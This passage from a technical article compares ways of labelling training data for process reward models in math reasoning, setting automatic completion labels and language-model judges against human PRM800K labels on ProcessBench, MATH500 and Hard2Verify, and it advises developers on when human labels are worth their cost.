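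The drawback is that nothing outside the model corrects its labels. If the model's probabilities don't show that "15 + 5 = 20" is a mistake, the PRM can't learn this from them. The method also benefited from earlier human work, because its training solutions came from PRM800K, and Lightman and colleagues had selected most of them with PRMs trained on human labels.

| Training signal | Needs known answers | Base model of the PRM | ProcessBench average |
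|---|---|---|---|
| CPMI | yes | Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.6 |
| Right-or-wrong labels for solutions | yes | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 40.2 |
| A model's own judgements | no | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 48.4 |
| Human labels from PRM800K | shown to labellers | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 56.5 |

The base models and training solutions differ, so the table is not a ranking of the methods. Only the second and last rows share a base model, and between those two, human labels score 16 points higher.

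### Choosing answers

Luo and colleagues compared OmegaPRM's data with PRM800K by training PRMs on each. The PRMs then weighted a vote among 64 solutions to each MATH500 problem. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Training data for the PRM | Gemini Pro | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain majority vote) | 67.2 | 54.7 |
| *Math-Shepherd* | 67.2 | 57.4 |
| Step-by-step completions by their own Gemini model | 67.2 | 55.2 |
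| PRM800K | 67.6 | 57.2 |
| OmegaPRM | 69.4 | 58.2 |

OmegaPRM's lead over the human labels is nine of the 500 problems for Gemini and five for Gemma, which is suggestive but small. According to the abstract, the method improved Gemini Pro from 51 to 69.4 per cent, but most of that gain comes from voting, which alone reaches 67.2 per cent.

PRM800K was also at a disadvantage with Gemini Pro because its solutions came from a GPT-4 model, whereas OmegaPRM's came from the Gemini model it was used to help. Human labels did much better in Lightman and colleagues' own tests, where the labelled solutions and the test solutions came from the same model. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, their PRM chose a right answer 72.9 per cent of the time, compared with 61.3 for a majority vote. Using solutions from the same model isn't enough, though, because the step-by-step labels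 in the table also came from Gemini solutions and gave no improvement over the vote for that model.

### Finding the first error

ProcessBench tests a different ability, finding the first wrong step. If *a* is a PRM's accuracy on faulty solutions and *b* its accuracy on sound ones, its F1 score is

2ab / (a + b)

The score is low if either accuracy is low, so a PRM can't score well by marking everything as correct. On the MATH part, a PRM trained on PRM800K scored 62.6 and the original *Math-Shepherd* PRM scored 29.5. The two PRMs had different base models, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the labels from that of the base model.

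Zhang and colleagues removed this difference by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on labels from four sources: the *Math-Shepherd* dataset; 860,000 of their own solutions, labelled using eight completions per step; the same solutions, with each step judged by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct; and 264,000 samples from PRM800K. The last column shows accuracy when the PRM chose the best of eight solutions, averaged over seven problem sets.

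| Source of labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completions, *Math-Shepherd* | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 64.3 |
| Completions, Zhang and colleagues | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 65.9 |
| Language model judge, same solutions | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 65.3 |
| People, PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 64.9 |

The new base model raises *Math-Shepherd*'s score on the MATH part only from 29.5 to 31.6, so it explains about two of the 33 points between *Math-Shepherd* and the human labels. The rest comes from differences in the labels and the solutions. Although PRM800K covers only MATH problems, it also gave the best results on the two Olympiad-level sets.

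The two middle rows give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in their labels. The judge's labels gave a higher score on every set except GSM8K. On OlympiadBench, the PRM trained on completion labels recognised only 41 per cent of the sound solutions, compared with 97 per cent for the PRM trained on the judge's labels. This fits the false alarms that completions cause on hard problems. On GSM8K, the PRM trained on completion labels found 62 per cent of the first errors, compared with 44 per cent for the other, so completion labels can be the better choice on easy problems.

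The last column gives nearly the opposite ranking. Zhang and colleagues' completion labels gave the best result, human labels came third, and none of the PRMs beat a majority vote, which scored 66.2. Counting right answers doesn't penalise a PRM for accepting bad reasoning. ProcessBench's MATH solutions include 94 with a right answer and a wrong step. The PRM trained on PRM800K found the error in 50 per cent of them, and the one trained on *Math-Shepherd* in 9.6 per cent. A PRM that rejects such solutions can lose accuracy when only the final answer counts.

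Zhang and colleagues also found that several public PRMs give their lowest score to the last step more than 40 per cent of the time, which suggests that they mostly judge the answer. OmegaPRM can therefore be slightly better for choosing answers even if human labels are much better for finding errors.

### Keeping labels on which a judge agrees

Zhang and colleagues then combined two automatic sources of labels, keeping a solution only if the completion label and the judge's label marked the same step as the first error. This left about 40 per cent of the 860,000 solutions. A PRM trained on this smaller set did clearly better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the completion labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

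The filter reduced the training data needed but didn't necessarily save money. A developer who keeps 40 per cent of the labelled solutions has to label two and a half for every one used, with eight completions per step as well as a judge. At this scale, the judge alone would have produced a similar PRM.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with three million samples, half of which passed the filter. Hard and soft labels gave similar results before filtering, but hard labels were much better afterwards. The team suggests that noise had hidden the difference. Requiring more than one successful completion for a "correct" label made the PRM worse, and Li and colleagues later found the same with image-based problems.

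Two released PRMs were trained with this method and without human step labels. The smaller one, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, averaged 73.5 on ProcessBench, 17 points above the PRM trained on PRM800K with the same base model. It also did better than the judge that had filtered its labels, which scored 61.2. The first filtered set had only matched the judge's labels, so much of the gain probably comes from the larger and different training data. Still, the result shows that automatic labels can produce a better error finder than an existing set of human labels, though not that an automatic label is better than a human label for the same solution.

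### Scores of PRMs and general models

Hard2Verify is a harder test of the same ability. Pandit and colleagues collected 80 problems from recent Olympiads and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solve them. Mathematical experts labelled each step of 200 solutions. More than three-quarters of the samples are open-ended problems, such as proofs, where checking the final answer isn't enough to tell whether a solution is right. The table compares scores for finding the first error, calculated the same way for both benchmarks.

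| Model | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as judge | 61.2 | 16.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as judge | 58.0 | 2.5 |
| o1-mini as judge | 87.9 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | – | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B as judge | – | 60.6 |
| GPT-5 as judge | – | 69.7 |

The ProcessBench scores are from January 2025 and the Hard2Verify scores from October 2025, so newer general models should do better. General models that reason at length already scored higher than specialised PRMs on both benchmarks. The large drop for the PRMs has several possible causes besides difficulty. For example, Hard2Verify also counts a step as wrong if it doesn't justify its claims sufficiently, and PRMs trained on problems with checkable answers have had little training in judging justification.

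Weak judges mostly failed by approving almost every step. In one case, a 36-billion-parameter model accepted a solution that proved a general claim for only one input. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher, at 75.7 and 62.8, when Pandit and colleagues asked for a verdict on every step and took the first one marked wrong than when they asked directly for the first error. Some weaker models scored lower with the step-by-step method.

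Longer reasoning also helped. When judging individual steps, gpt-oss-120B scored 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting and 74.6 at its highest. A majority vote among many short judgements by the smaller gpt-oss-20B brought almost no improvement. For a developer who labels steps with a judge model, one long judgement per solution is therefore a better first use of compute than several short ones.

Researchers still use these benchmarks in 2026. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) includes GPT-5.4-mini as a direct judge on Hard2Verify. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) uses both benchmarks and distinguishes under-critical mistakes, where a judge accepts a faulty solution, from over-critical mistakes, where it rejects a sound solution.

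A stronger judge can still reject correct work and miss errors. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a test of advanced proofs, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting rejected 95 valid proofs, nearly all because it was too strict. It also missed many errors in reasoning and structure, although it made relatively few such errors in its own proofs. So a model's skill at solving problems doesn't reliably predict how well it will label solutions.

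### When human labels are worth buying

Human labels are most valuable for testing. Every comparison of error finding above relies on a test set in which people marked the errors. A test set labelled by completions or a judge would share the faults of the training labels. As in the audit before training, a few hundred solutions are enough, and they should come from the model whose work the PRM will score.

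For training on problems with known answers, a developer should normally start with automatic labels. A good judge is a sensible first choice for hard problems, and completions are a useful second check. People can then label some of the solutions on which the two disagree. A filter like Zhang and colleagues' would reject about 6,000 of 10,000 solutions, and labelling 500 of these at five minutes each would take about 42 hours. To use that time well, the developer could follow Lightman and colleagues and pick wrong-answer solutions that the current PRM rates highly. None of these studies tested this combination, so the developer would be wise to measure the improvement from a first batch of labels before paying for more.

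A developer who only wants to choose among final answers has less reason to pay for human labels. Majority voting is a strong and nearly free alternative, and in tests by Luo's and Zhang's groups, models trained on PRM800K's human labels did only slightly better or no better. The main evidence for buying labels in this case comes from Lightman and colleagues, whose results apply to labels on the same model's solutions. Such labels lose some of their value when the developer switches to a new model that makes different mistakes, whereas an automatic method can be rerun on the new model.

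Completion tests, CPMI and right-or-wrong answer labels all need an answer that a program can check, so only judges, unsupervised PRMs and people can label proofs and other open-ended problems. At two and a half hours per solution, labelling 10,000 Olympiad-level proofs would take 25,000 hours, so people can't realistically supply a large training set. But they can label enough proofs to measure how often a judge is too strict or too lenient, and the developer can use those results to improve the judge's instructions before it labels the rest.

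Developers can also use human labels to train a model that labels more solutions. Lightman and colleagues used their large PRM in place of people to label up to 200 solutions per problem for training smaller models. This spreads the cost of the original labels over a much larger dataset, though the smaller models will also learn the large PRM's mistakes. The approach makes the most sense when a developer expects to train many PRMs on similar problems and no general model judges those problems well enough.
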